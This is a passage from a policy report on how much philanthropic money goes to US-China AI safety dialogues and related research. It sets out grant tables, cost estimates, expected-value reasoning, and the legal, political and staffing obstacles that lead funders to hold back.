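The Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has received the most money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $580,000 for it. The fund's *Initiative Committee*, which chooses projects itself instead of taking applications, gave the dialogues another $500,000 that year. The first grant went through the research organisation FAR.AI, which hosted the forum until it became independent (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025).

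The dialogues also receive money from the Packard Foundation, which is outside the usual circle of AI safety funders. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 for them in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

The Carnegie Endowment has received money for research and talks. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, granted it $443,732 over two years for a project on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan (*Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, 2025). Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* describes a further $300,000, partly from its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund and partly from a group of donors. This second grant is for advising AI laboratories and officials, holding Track 2 dialogues on extreme risks, and getting safety measures into any future large partnership between government and AI companies.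 Singer, who directs Carnegie's China AI Initiative with Sheehan, convenes dialogues of this kind.

Founders Pledge also gave $429,000 for a Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, which it designed with the US National Academy of Sciences. Many American organisations hold unofficial talks with China and Russia without knowing what the others are doing, so they duplicate some topics and miss others. The Conclave is meant to bring the people involved together twice a year. It covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

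The Oxford China Policy Lab is the main recipient of funding for expertise on China. Its support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $219,000 in 2024 to $719,000 in 2025, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The lab will get $239,000 of the 2025 amount only if other donors also give.

The smallest grant went to AI Governance Exchange, one of the three organisations that Dickens named as working on international cooperation on AI safety. In *AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding*, Sun asked for $20,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, and raised $12,365. The two founders wanted to register a nonprofit in Singapore and attend an April 2025 machine-learning conference there that would bring together Chinese and American researchers. They had raised nothing in the previous year and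 were living on savings.

The Initiative Committee made four verification grants totalling $900,000 for prototypes of "flexible hardware-enabled governors". These devices attach to AI chips and could enforce agreed limits on how an owner uses the chips.

| Recipient | Funder | Kind of work | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Forum | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Dialogues | $1,080,000 | |
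| Safe AI Forum | Packard Foundation | Dialogues | | $300,000 |
| Conclave | Founders Pledge | Coordinating dialogues | $429,000 | |
| Carnegie | Founders Pledge and others | Dialogues and advice | | $300,000 |
| Carnegie | Good Ventures | Research | | $443,732 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Survival and Flourishing Fund | China expertise | $219,000 | $719,000 |
| AI Governance Exchange | Donors on Manifund | Contacts with China | | $12,365 |
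| Chip-governor projects | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Verification | $900,000 | |
| **Total** | | | **$2,628,000** | **$1,775,097** |

The two-year Good Ventures grant appears in full under 2025. So does the Founders Pledge grant to Carnegie, because planning for that project only started in December 2024.

Spending may not have fallen by a third. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists two more grants, worth $1,167,513 in total, without dates. If both were made in 2025, that year's total would be $2.9 million and spending would have risen.

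None of the money in the table goes to a laboratory or research group in China, although some of it pays for Chinese scientists to attend meetings. Support from a single funder can disappear quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the Safe AI Forum over $1 million in 2024, but its 2025 announcement, which lists most of that round's grants, doesn't mention the forum.

### Compared with all AI safety giving

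Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million that year, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), and about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round went to AI. These add up to about $440 million, but Coefficient Giving's figure may exclude its AI governance grants. If it does, the total is too low and the US-China share is below 0.4%.

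That share is of funding for all AI safety work, most of which is technical research. The 2021 guess that fewer than 10% of people in AI governance worked on coordination between China and the West was about a much narrower field. If governance received a tenth of the $440 million (a proportion made up for illustration), the recorded US-China grants would be 4% of governance funding.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives a cleaner comparison because it publishes most of its grants. The Oxford China Policy Lab received 2.4% of the AI money in the fund's 2025 round. The share rises to 4.6% if we include the Singapore AI Safety Hub ($336,000) and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative ($311,000), which do related work but also much else. In 2024, grants for the dialogues, the Oxford lab and the chip governors made up about 5% of the fund's giving to all causes, based on a yearly total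 of $41 million from Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

These percentages are some evidence of how informed people value the work. In the fund's main process, each evaluator estimates how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, and an algorithm uses the estimates to divide the money. Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, can then adjust the result. Evaluators therefore have to compare giving the next dollar to a China policy group with giving it to, say, a group that tests models. In 2024, two of the three panels of evaluators recommended money for the Oxford lab, and only one did for the Safe AI Forum. In 2025, all three recommended money for the Oxford lab. The evaluators seem to think that US-China work deserves a share several times larger than it gets across the whole field, but still a small one. But they could choose only among the groups that applied, so a shortage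 of applicants would also keep the share low.

If Coefficient Giving had put 2.4% of its $351 million into US-China work, that would have been $8.4 million. The table shows only one such grant, to Sheehan's project, worth about $222,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's earlier two-year grant to the same project, made in 2022, was worth $299,000 a year, so annual support fell by a quarter. Over the same period, the funder's AI budget grew several times over, from about $46 million in 2023 according to Longterm Wiki. This is only one project, however, and Carnegie found other donors.

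Donors looking for neglected work can also find it outside US-China relations. Dickens estimates that work to get safety policies adopted, such as drafting laws and briefing legislators, receives less than a tenth as much money as research does.

### Money outside the public record

The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, but published accounts don't give amounts. This is a serious gap, because the dialogue has run since 2019 and is probably one of the more expensive dialogues. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* also notes that the total of Coefficient Giving's nonpublic grants is unknown. US-China work could be especially likely to go unreported, because donors may have good reason to keep a grant for a sensitive dialogue private.

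Some groups receive general support, and nobody outside them can say how much of that money paid for US-China work. In its 2025 round the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, which later published Plan A, and $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers wrote the draft treaty for a long halt. Both organisations also do work unrelated to China. The Institute for Security and Technology received $400,000 in 2024, two years before one of its staff joined the April 2026 visit to Shanghai and Beijing.

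A generous count would include all the money for the AI Futures Project, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the two broader groups in Oxford and Singapore, plus Open Philanthropy's undated grants to the Safe AI Forum. That would raise the 2025 total to $7.2 million, or 1.6% of the $440 million. The share would reach 5% only if donors had spent another $15 million that doesn't appear in these records. This is possible, since the largest funders may have made several big private grants, but it would require far more activity than the known dialogues and research groups suggest.

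Governments and companies also pay for some of the work. Singapore's government hosted the Singapore Consensus conferences, and AI companies paid the salaries of staff who contributed. The Chinese government pays part of the cost of many dialogues through state-backed universities and think tanks, and the older American foundations also contribute. Counting all this money would make the field look much less neglected, but donors control only part of it and can't easily redirect the rest.

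### What a dialogue costs

None of the grant records gives the price of a single meeting, but two of them allow a rough estimate.

The Conclave's $429,000 grant pays for two meetings a year, which comes to about $215,000 per meeting if the grant covers one year and about $107,000 if it covers two. These figures include money spent on setting up the forum. Its participants are mostly American, so a meeting with Chinese delegates would probably cost more.

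The International Dialogues on AI Safety had held five sessions by early 2026, according to the prize essay in China Focus. The Safe AI Forum's recorded grants total $2.7 million, or about $540,000 per session. This overstates the cost of a session, because the forum also does research and holds smaller meetings, and some of the money will pay for future events. Donors who don't publish their grants may also have contributed, which would raise the figure.

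Travel explains some of the difference between these numbers and the price of an ordinary workshop. Delegations to the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have included nearly 40 experts. If flights, hotel and meals cost $5,000 per person (an assumed figure), the total is about $200,000, not counting interpreters or the staff who spend months arranging the agenda. AI Governance Exchange budgeted $1,000 for the venue and logistics of small workshops in Singapore and $3,000 for travel and accommodation. Its budget was this small because the researchers it wanted to meet were already coming to a conference.

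A reasonable estimate for the cost of a high-level meeting is therefore $100,000 to $500,000. At two meetings a year, a three-year series would cost $600,000 to $3 million. The lower figure is less than 0.2% of Coefficient Giving's 2025 budget for AI safety, so cost can't be what keeps large funders from supporting dialogues.

More money also does not always lead quickly to more dialogues. When Founders Pledge published its figures, donors had put $5.1 million into its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, and the fund had granted $2.1 million to 12 organisations and projects. The fund's managers had described its focus as defusing great-power competition. They either had not yet found uses for all the money or were deliberately holding some back for later.

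### New money and official attention in 2026

AI safety funding has grown sharply since 2025. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to it in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion for the year. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) gives the organisation's 2025 total for all causes, including global health and farm animals, as just over $1 billion. AI safety could therefore receive as much from Coefficient Giving in 2026 as all its causes together did in 2025.

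Other funders are growing too. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that the running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. At that pace, Longview would direct about $354 million in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to stay at $20 million to $40 million.

Donated shares in AI companies could provide far more money. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer valued these pledges at about $37.8 billion, based on the company's early 2026 valuation. Giving 0.4% of that to US-China work would provide about $150 million, or 85 times the recorded total for 2025. But the pledges aren't legally binding, and their value depends on the share price and on when the founders can sell. Chinese participants might also be wary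 of a dialogue funded by shares in an American AI company that supports export controls.

There is little sign yet that the new money has reached US-China work. Packard's 2026 grant to the International Dialogues was half the size of its 2025 grant. In the first half of the year, Founders Pledge directed over $1 million to frontier AI projects, only some of which involved China. Coefficient Giving has started Project Tailwind to encourage more ambitious new safety initiatives, and a large proposal for US-China work might fit within it.

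Giving by Coefficient Giving, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund is on course to roughly triple between 2025 and 2026. US-China grants would have to grow from $1.8 million to more than $5 million to keep pace. If they don't grow, US-China work will become more neglected relative to the rest of the field. If returns are roughly logarithmic, an extra dollar does a third as much good in a field whose funding has tripled.

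Officials' direct work also counts, and it adds to the total resources going to this work. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the two governments assigned 20 full-time officials to the AI dialogue and the incident channel, at $250,000 a year each. That would come to $5 million a year, almost three times the recorded grants for 2025.

The officials' work may not replace the work that donors fund. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to test models with authority over national security and the means to coordinate diplomacy. Before May 2026, the organizers of a private dialogue could hope to persuade the governments to talk. Now that the governments are talking, another meeting with that aim is less useful, and technical work has become more useful, such as drafting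 a threshold for the incident channel or designing a test that both countries can run. Donors could fund this work for the cost of a few researchers' salaries. Funding for the subject as a whole has grown, but the preparation that officials lack the time or skills to do may still be badly underfunded.

### What one more grant might achieve

A donor can estimate the value of a grant by first estimating how much it raises the chance that the US and China reach a working agreement. The donor then multiplies that figure by the amount of catastrophic risk the agreement would remove and divides by the grant's cost.

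The numbers below are for a three-year series of dialogues. The costs are based on the grants above, but the other two rows are illustrative, and nobody has measured either.

| Input | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of an agreement | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 times |
| Risk the agreement removes | 0.1 percentage points | 1 percentage point | 10 times |
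| Cost of the series | $3 million | $600,000 | 5 times |

With the pessimistic inputs, each $1 million lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 300 million. With the optimistic inputs, the reduction is 5,000 times as large, or 1 in 60,000. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the same $1 million saves an average of about three lives in the first case and nearly 17,000 in the second, so a donor could use this range to justify almost any decision.

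The rise in the chance of an agreement matters most, and its range is the widest because there is so little evidence. Even for the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, nobody can show that a private dialogue made a difference. The effect could also be negative, for example if a leak from a meeting made officials distrust the process.

If the benefits of US-China work grow logarithmically with spending, and donors spend five times as much as the records show, the next dollar does a fifth as much good as the records imply. An error of that size would change a donor's conclusion less than the uncertainty about what dialogues achieve. Better evidence of the dialogues' influence would therefore be more useful than more complete grant records. A funder could collect some by asking officials, in confidence, which private proposals they had used.

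The extremes of the range are also less likely than they look, because the first two inputs depend on each other. An agreement to exchange safety practices is fairly easy to influence but would remove only a little risk. A verified pause could remove much more, but a few meetings among experts would hardly change its chances. Suppose a series of meetings costs $1.5 million. If it raises the chance of the modest agreement by 1 in 1,000, and that agreement would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points, each $1 million lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 1.5 million. If it instead raises the chance of a pause by 1 in 100,000, and the pause would cut risk by 1 percentage point, each $1 million lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 15 million. The modest aim does better here only because the meetings are assumed to affect its chances 100 times as much, while the pause removes just ten times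 as much risk. Someone who thinks the modest agreement would remove almost no risk should favor aiming for the pause.

Donors can avoid choosing a single estimate of how much a dialogue raises the chance of an agreement by calculating the increase it would need to beat their next-best option. Suppose $1 million of technical research would lower catastrophic risk by 1 in 10 million. A $1.5 million dialogue series aimed at an agreement that would cut risk by 0.3 percentage points is then the better grant if it raises the chance of that agreement by more than 1 in 20,000. Many dialogue participants would say theirs easily passes this threshold, which sounds low, but the research figure is just as much of a guess. A donor who makes generous assumptions about one should make equally generous assumptions about the other.

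## Why AI safety funders hold back

A donor who can only guess at the value of technical research and US-China dialogues still has to choose between them, and the large AI safety funders have mostly chosen research. None of them appears to have published its reasons. In late 2024, Open Philanthropy's AI governance team explained how it decides on grants in general. It said that it turns down the vast majority of proposals, often because another funder would suit them better, and that most outside guesses about why it rejected something are wrong.

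That warning applies to US-China work too. Funders may prefer a different strategy, or face legal and political obstacles. They may also find too few people to fund, doubt that they could measure the results, or fear doing harm. The evidence mostly shows that these factors exist, but rarely shows that one of them stopped a particular grant.

### Support for an American lead

A funder who thinks the world is safer with the United States ahead will pay for research on keeping advanced chips out of China and may see talks as a distraction. Transformer suggests that Open Philanthropy's money supported this strategy. It describes two think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the RAND Corporation, as part of a group that appears to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China.

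Much of the evidence concerns people who moved between these institutions and the government. Jason Matheny founded CSET, worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and now runs RAND. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET while in the White House. Saif Khan, who studied semiconductor policy at CSET, joined the National Security Council in 2021. In October 2022 the administration announced its first broad export controls on AI chips, which stopped designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls the controls a landmark in US-China relations, and the news site Semafor has called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of them.

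Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, before the export controls. This was almost all of the centre's funding and more than 50 times the US-China grants on record for 2025. The RAND money mostly can't have contributed to the controls, because the earliest RAND gift on the foundation's grant pages dates from April 2023, but it could have affected later rounds. In October 2023 Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

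Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work in government through a $2.9 million grant to start the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon's profiles describe one fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who researched them at the office that administers them.

Those involved deny that donors directed the policy. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had worked his entire career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and that in the White House he answered only to President Biden and senior staff. Georgetown continued to pay his salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct its fellows' work. Transformer prints no reply from Open Philanthropy, CSET or RAND.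 A RAND spokesman has defended the think tank's role in a different policy, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, by saying that RAND does research and shares it (DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023)).

Open Philanthropy didn't mention a lead over China in its stated reasons for the RAND grants. Open Philanthropy (2024) praised Matheny's record at CSET, in the White House and at an intelligence research agency, and said it wanted policymakers to have the information they need. It has also said that its AI teams spend almost no time advocating particular policies, and that its grantees often argue for different policies, sometimes nearly opposite ones. But a funder can influence policy through its choice of grantees, even if it never tells them what to recommend.

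Critics also point to a financial interest. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic has lobbied to keep the controls. In 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. The investment can't explain the original decision to fund CSET, because the grants began in 2019, two years before he invested.

Some of the money spent on this network also helped Americans understand China. 80,000 Hours cites a CSET estimate that the Chinese government's spending on AI research is within an order of magnitude of the US government's, whereas American defence officials had been quoting a figure perhaps a hundred times too high. CSET also translates Chinese policy documents, which helps anyone preparing for talks. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) reports that RAND received $10.5 million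 in October 2023 to spend at Matheny's discretion, and that he used part of it for a new centre on China studies. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) lists the centre again under a further gift of $2.5 million.

Open Philanthropy wasn't hostile to engagement either. It counted the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety among its grantees' achievements for 2023 and compared it to Pugwash. It has also supported the Safe AI Forum and Matt Sheehan's project at Carnegie. It has given much more to American technology policy than to dialogue, but its grants don't show that it gave up dialogue to pay for policy work.

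The case for this strategy is weaker than it looked in 2022. Export controls raised the cost of AI development in China, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 and R1 models on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same concern as Ó hÉigeartaigh, that talk of a race could push China into one. A funder who accepted both points would have more reason to pay for talks, though a funder who wanted the controls only to gain time could be satisfied with the controls.

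### The law in China and the United States

Funding a research group in Beijing is much harder than funding one in Singapore. China's law on foreign non-governmental organisations (NGOs), in force since January 2017, covers foundations and think tanks from outside the mainland. A foundation can open a registered office if it finds a Chinese government body willing to supervise it and the police approve. Without an office, it can run a temporary activity for up to a year with certain kinds of Chinese partner, such as a state university. A foundation that does neither may not pay anyone to carry out activities in mainland China, and a Chinese person who knowingly takes its money can be detained for up to ten days.

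Suppose an American foundation without a Chinese office wants to give $200,000 to a laboratory at a Beijing university, which will test whether AI models can copy themselves. The process would look roughly like this:

1. The foundation checks the university against US sanctions and trade-restriction lists.
2. It satisfies American tax law. It can get a professional opinion that the university is equivalent to a US charity, or it can investigate the university, sign an agreement on how the money may be used, and collect reports. A private foundation that skips this step normally owes a tax of 20% of the grant, or $40,000 here. (A state university may count as part of a foreign government, which makes this step simpler.)
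3. The university agrees to act as the Chinese partner and gets any approvals it needs from its own supervisors.
4. The university files the plan with the police at least 15 days before work begins.
5. The foundation pays the money into the university's bank account.
6. The university reports to the police on the work and the spending within 30 days of the end of the project. The foundation reports the grant to the US tax authorities.

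An experienced foundation can handle the registration and tax rules. The Ford Foundation has a registered office in Beijing, and American foundations follow the tax rules whenever they give abroad. The police filing is probably the greater deterrent, because a Chinese scientist would have to tell the police that Americans were paying for research into how AI might escape control. Chinese law also forbids foreign NGOs from endangering national security or funding political activities, and both terms are broad.

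Independent groups are even harder to fund. The law's list of permitted partners doesn't include companies, so a private consultancy doesn't qualify. The law also forbids foreign NGOs from funding for-profit activities, which is an obstacle to buying research from the consultancy instead. Exchanges between universities, or between scientific institutes, fall under separate rules, so a foundation could pay an American university for its share of a joint project with a Chinese one.

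American trade restrictions are another problem. 80,000 Hours warns that they apply to several organisations that would be obvious partners for safety work, including Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Huawei, SenseTime and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The restrictions mainly concern American goods, software and technology, so paying for a scientist's flight is less risky than giving the scientist unpublished code.

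The rules can also change suddenly. According to the Brennan Center, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers in 2026 to direct Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most capable models, for all foreign nationals. An American laboratory planning to test those models with a visiting Chinese researcher would have had to change its plans.

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act applies to people who do political or publicity work in the United States at the order or request of a foreign government, organisation or individual, so paying for research in Beijing wouldn't normally fall under it. But an American who returned from a dialogue and lobbied Congress at a Chinese institute's request might have to register. The act exempts purely academic and scientific work, but this exemption may not cover a participant who tries to change policy.

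These laws help explain why none of the recorded grants went to a laboratory in mainland China, but not why so little money goes to organisers elsewhere, who can invite Chinese experts to a third country. Sun, the co-founder of AI Governance Exchange, estimated that setting up a nonprofit in Singapore would cost about $5,000, including legal advice, a local director and a registered address. An existing American charity could have received donations on the group's behalf, but Sun declined this because it would have made the group US-based and less neutral.

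### Political exposure in Washington and Beijing

Groups that advise Congress need legislators' trust, and contact with Chinese experts can put it at risk. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The head of the American Edge Project, a lobbying group that Meta funds, said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign against American data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

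By September, Bessent was leading the government's own AI talks with China. The political risk of engagement can therefore fall quickly once a president wants a deal, and it could rise just as quickly if the talks fail. A think tank with ten staff and one important contact in Congress is also more vulnerable to this kind of criticism than a prominent senator like Sanders, who can survive it.

Environmental groups faced this problem earlier. In 2018 two leading Republicans on the House Natural Resources Committee asked the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American group with an office in Beijing, whether it should register as a foreign agent because of its work in China. The inquiry shows that even a nonprofit working on pollution can attract this suspicion.

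Open Philanthropy already had political critics. Lazzaro (2023) summarised a *Politico* investigation that accused it of covertly influencing Washington by paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that such fellows might serve their funders instead of the public, and named Moskovitz. These critics accused the foundation of serving AI companies, not China, but a funder already accused of secret influence has good reason to avoid confidential meetings with people close to the Chinese government.

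No public statement shows that Open Philanthropy rejected a US-China grant for this reason, but Open Philanthropy has acknowledged a similar limit elsewhere. Good Ventures said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of conservative AI policy advocacy, so Open Philanthropy recommended that work to other donors. At least one of the largest sources of AI safety money therefore doesn't choose grants purely by how much risk they would reduce.

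Grantees also have political reasons to describe their work as competition with China. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. A proposal to track smuggled chips fits this political mood much better than one to bring Chinese engineers to a workshop. But people who engage with China don't always lose their access in Washington. Jack Shanahan's team met Pentagon staff before its talks in Thailand, and several former officials have taken part in dialogues for years.

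The danger to Chinese partners may be greater. In 2022 one American specialist judged that most mainland universities would find it far too risky to take American money for research on great-power relations or biological threats. Americans have been similarly wary of Chinese money, and most US universities that hosted Confucius Institutes, the language centres Beijing supported, closed them under political pressure.

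There seems to be no public case of a Chinese AI safety researcher losing a job or facing charges because of an American grant. This is weak reassurance, since neither the researcher nor the authorities would have much reason to publicise such a case. Organisers can reduce the danger by letting Chinese universities pay for their own delegates and using foreign money only for the venue and the American delegates.

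### Too few people who can do the work

Few people can organise US-China talks well. A good organiser needs to follow a technical discussion in Mandarin, know which ministry deals with the subject, and have contacts whom officials in both countries trust. By one rough count in 2022, only about 700 people outside China and outside government did China research that could inform American policy. Their salaries came to about $70 million a year. Perhaps five of the Americans among them worked on China's semiconductor policy. The person who made the count warned that some of the figures could be wrong by a factor of two, and was also asking donors to fund more China research.

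Young analysts struggle to enter the field. The same count found about 25 full-time openings a year for people under 26 at American think tanks and similar organisations. Many of these jobs required a master's degree, and successful candidates often spent months as interns first. The proposal estimated that $10 million over two years could double the number of young China analysts who found work. If that meant 25 extra people a year, each would cost about $200,000.

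That would be a small sum for Coefficient Giving, but the benefits would come slowly. The US government's language school allows 88 weeks of full-time study for Mandarin. Someone who began in 2027 and then had to learn about AI would be unlikely to run a serious dialogue before 2030, and building trust could take longer. A donor who expects dangerous AI within two years would do better to hire people who already know China and teach them about AI. This would be faster, but the new hires would have to leave other work on China.

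Governments make the shortage worse. According to 80,000 Hours, time in China can keep an American from holding a security clearance, more than six months of study abroad may disqualify a Chinese applicant from certain public-sector jobs, such as some police positions, and Britain vets Chinese postgraduates who want to study AI. Donors can't remove these barriers by offering salaries.

The shortage affects AI organisations as well as China specialists. Sun described advising several governance groups that were discussing hotlines and crisis procedures with China but lacked a basic understanding of the country. Sun was raising money to fill this gap, so had a reason to stress it. But Austin Chen of Manifund, who approved the project, also thought expertise connecting AI safety to China was badly needed, and named only two organisations that seemed to be doing good work.

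#### Chinese safety groups since 2023

In 2023 a gloomy assessment from inside China, published on a forum for AI safety researchers, found only one group in the country doing technical work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The group's founder was paying for everything and had failed to get funding from Western nonprofits. A member of the group replied that a lack of money was slowing its work. The assessment's author wondered why the founder hadn't received money from Chinese supporters of effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do as much good as possible and inspired many AI safety funders. The author guessed that they and the founder had each expected the other to get in touch if the group needed money.

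A funder looking for Chinese partners would now find many more than in 2023. 80,000 Hours lists safety research at Peking University, Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Fudan, and at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It also lists at least eight think tanks and university centres that work on AI governance. But most of these institutions have close links to the state, and the largest may not need American money.

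The 2023 assessment also gave advice that may have held up better. Its author thought that presenting AI safety as part of effective altruism put off Chinese engineers. The author's colleagues found the problem interesting and said they would consider working on it if the pay was good. If they are typical, well-paid research jobs would attract more Chinese engineers than campaigns about saving the world. Some readers with experience of China thought altruism had more appeal there than the author suggested, but nobody offered survey data.

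#### Whether the shortage is of people or of money

Funders often say they lack good projects, not money. Open Philanthropy said it had made few grants to conservative AI policy groups because, after years of searching, it had found only a few proposals good enough to support, even though millions of dollars were available. A critic replied that the foundation didn't know many of the people who could do the work, partly because of its own earlier choices.

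The same disagreement could arise over China. If a funder makes only one or two grants a year for US-China work, an expert at Brookings has little reason to leave a secure job to start a new organisation. The funder then receives few applications and concludes that the field has little to offer. A funder could test this by announcing a large fund for US-China AI work, keeping it open for several years, and seeing who applies. Founders Pledge's unspent money is a reason to doubt that many good projects are waiting for funding, although its fund is small and covers several other risks.

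Having more China experts might also do little to reduce the danger. A longtime CIA analyst of China who read the 2022 proposal thought a lack of understanding was not a major cause of the risk of war, and that ideology, material interests and institutional self-interest mattered more. The analyst still supported the proposal because better knowledge of China would be useful and very cheap compared with military spending.

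### Results that donors can't see

Dialogues are harder for donors to evaluate than technical research, which usually produces papers and code that other scientists can check. The report on a dialogue may be private and written by people who hope the donor will fund another. Staff at a large foundation can question the participants, but small donors have to rely on published statements, which usually leave out the most useful conversations.

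A donor could pay for a decade of US-China talks and still not know whether they did any good. Suppose the donor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a dialogue series works, meaning that it doubles the yearly chance of an agreement between the two governments from 5% to 10%. The chance of ten years passing without an agreement is about 35% if the series works (0.9¹⁰) and 60% if it doesn't (0.95¹⁰). After ten such years, the donor's confidence that the series works should fall only to about 37%. An agreement in the first year should raise it only to 67%.

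Funding ten series instead of one wouldn't solve this, because all ten would be trying to influence the same two governments. If an agreement followed, each of the ten organisers could claim credit for it.

This is a good reason to prefer technical research, but it doesn't explain why funders prefer other policy work to dialogues. A think tank's influence on the White House is just as hard to trace, and Matheny's remark about export controls was his own account of RAND's success. Open Philanthropy still let him decide how to spend millions of dollars because of his record. It could support an experienced dialogue organiser in the same way.

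Funders could also look at earlier steps, such as whether engineers in the other country had tried a test method after a meeting or whether an official had requested a draft. These checks wouldn't show that the risk had fallen, but they could reveal that a series of meetings had achieved nothing so far. The drawback is that organisers might choose safe topics that produce a countable result every year and avoid difficult ones.

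### How a grant could do harm

Most safety grants are too small to speed up Chinese AI through money alone. A $300,000 grant would equal about 0.015% of the $2 billion that Zhipu AI has raised. Sharing knowledge is the greater risk, because one useful training method shared at a grant-funded meeting can be worth far more than the grant. 80,000 Hours warns that someone who joins a Chinese AI company to make it safer may simply help it advance faster, and a donor who pays for joint research takes a similar risk. The donor can limit this risk by choosing subjects such as containment and emergency response.

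A government can also use private meetings to hide that it is stalling, which is Kimmel's worry about official ones. A donor could decide in advance to stop funding the meetings if, say, three rounds passed without either side sharing a test method. This would discourage delay, but it would leave no room for the slow progress that Ryan Hass expects from dialogues. A stopping rule therefore suits a technical exchange better than a dialogue that mainly builds trust.

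The most serious harm could fall on people who had nothing to do with the grant. If an American newspaper reported that an AI safety funder was paying for meetings with Chinese military researchers, opponents of safety laws could use the story against every group the funder supports. A company that disliked a bill on testing could say that the bill's supporters shared a donor with people who helped China, without having to argue about the bill's cost.

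A small chance of a scandal can outweigh a small benefit. Suppose a grant funds a US-China dialogue that raises the chance of a modest agreement by 1 in 1,000, and the agreement would cut catastrophic risk by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit is a reduction in risk of one in a million. Suppose the dialogue also has a 1% chance of causing a scandal that makes a federal safety law one percentage point less likely, and the law would have cut risk by one percentage point. The expected harm is also one in a million, so the grant achieves nothing on balance. These numbers are invented, and a dialogue that taught American legislators something about China might make a law more likely.

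In this example, a scandal would do more harm if the dialogue's donor also funded dozens of groups that advise Congress, because all of them would come under suspicion. The same dialogue could therefore be a bad grant for Coefficient Giving but a good one for a foundation with no other interests in AI policy.

### Which reasons a donor could remove

| Reason for holding back | What a donor could do | What would remain |
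|---|---|---|
| Preference for an American lead | Fund talks alongside work on the lead | A real disagreement about strategy |
| Legal barriers | Pay organisers outside mainland China | Police oversight of grants inside China |
| Political exposure | Leave sensitive dialogues to donors with fewer ties to Washington | Suspicion of the participants |
| Too few people | Offer jobs and several years of funding | Years of training and lost career options |
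| Unseen results | Pay for confidential interviews with officials | Too few agreements to learn much from |
| Possible harm | Choose safer subjects and prepare participants | Leaks and scandals |

The legal barriers justify spending little inside mainland China, but not on the subject as a whole. The shortage of people justifies slow growth, since a sudden $50 million would probably go to the same few experts or to people who knew too little. The shortage also makes it more important to start training people early. The difficulty of measuring results is a fair reason to prefer technical research, unless the donor thinks a successful dialogue would do far more good.

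Any donor who doubts that talks change what governments do has reason to be cautious, because money can't remove that doubt. If private dialogues have no effect on Washington or Beijing, paying for better organisers and more meetings would only waste more money. A preference for an American lead doesn't justify the same caution, because a donor can hold it and still fund talks on accidents, which could happen in either country.

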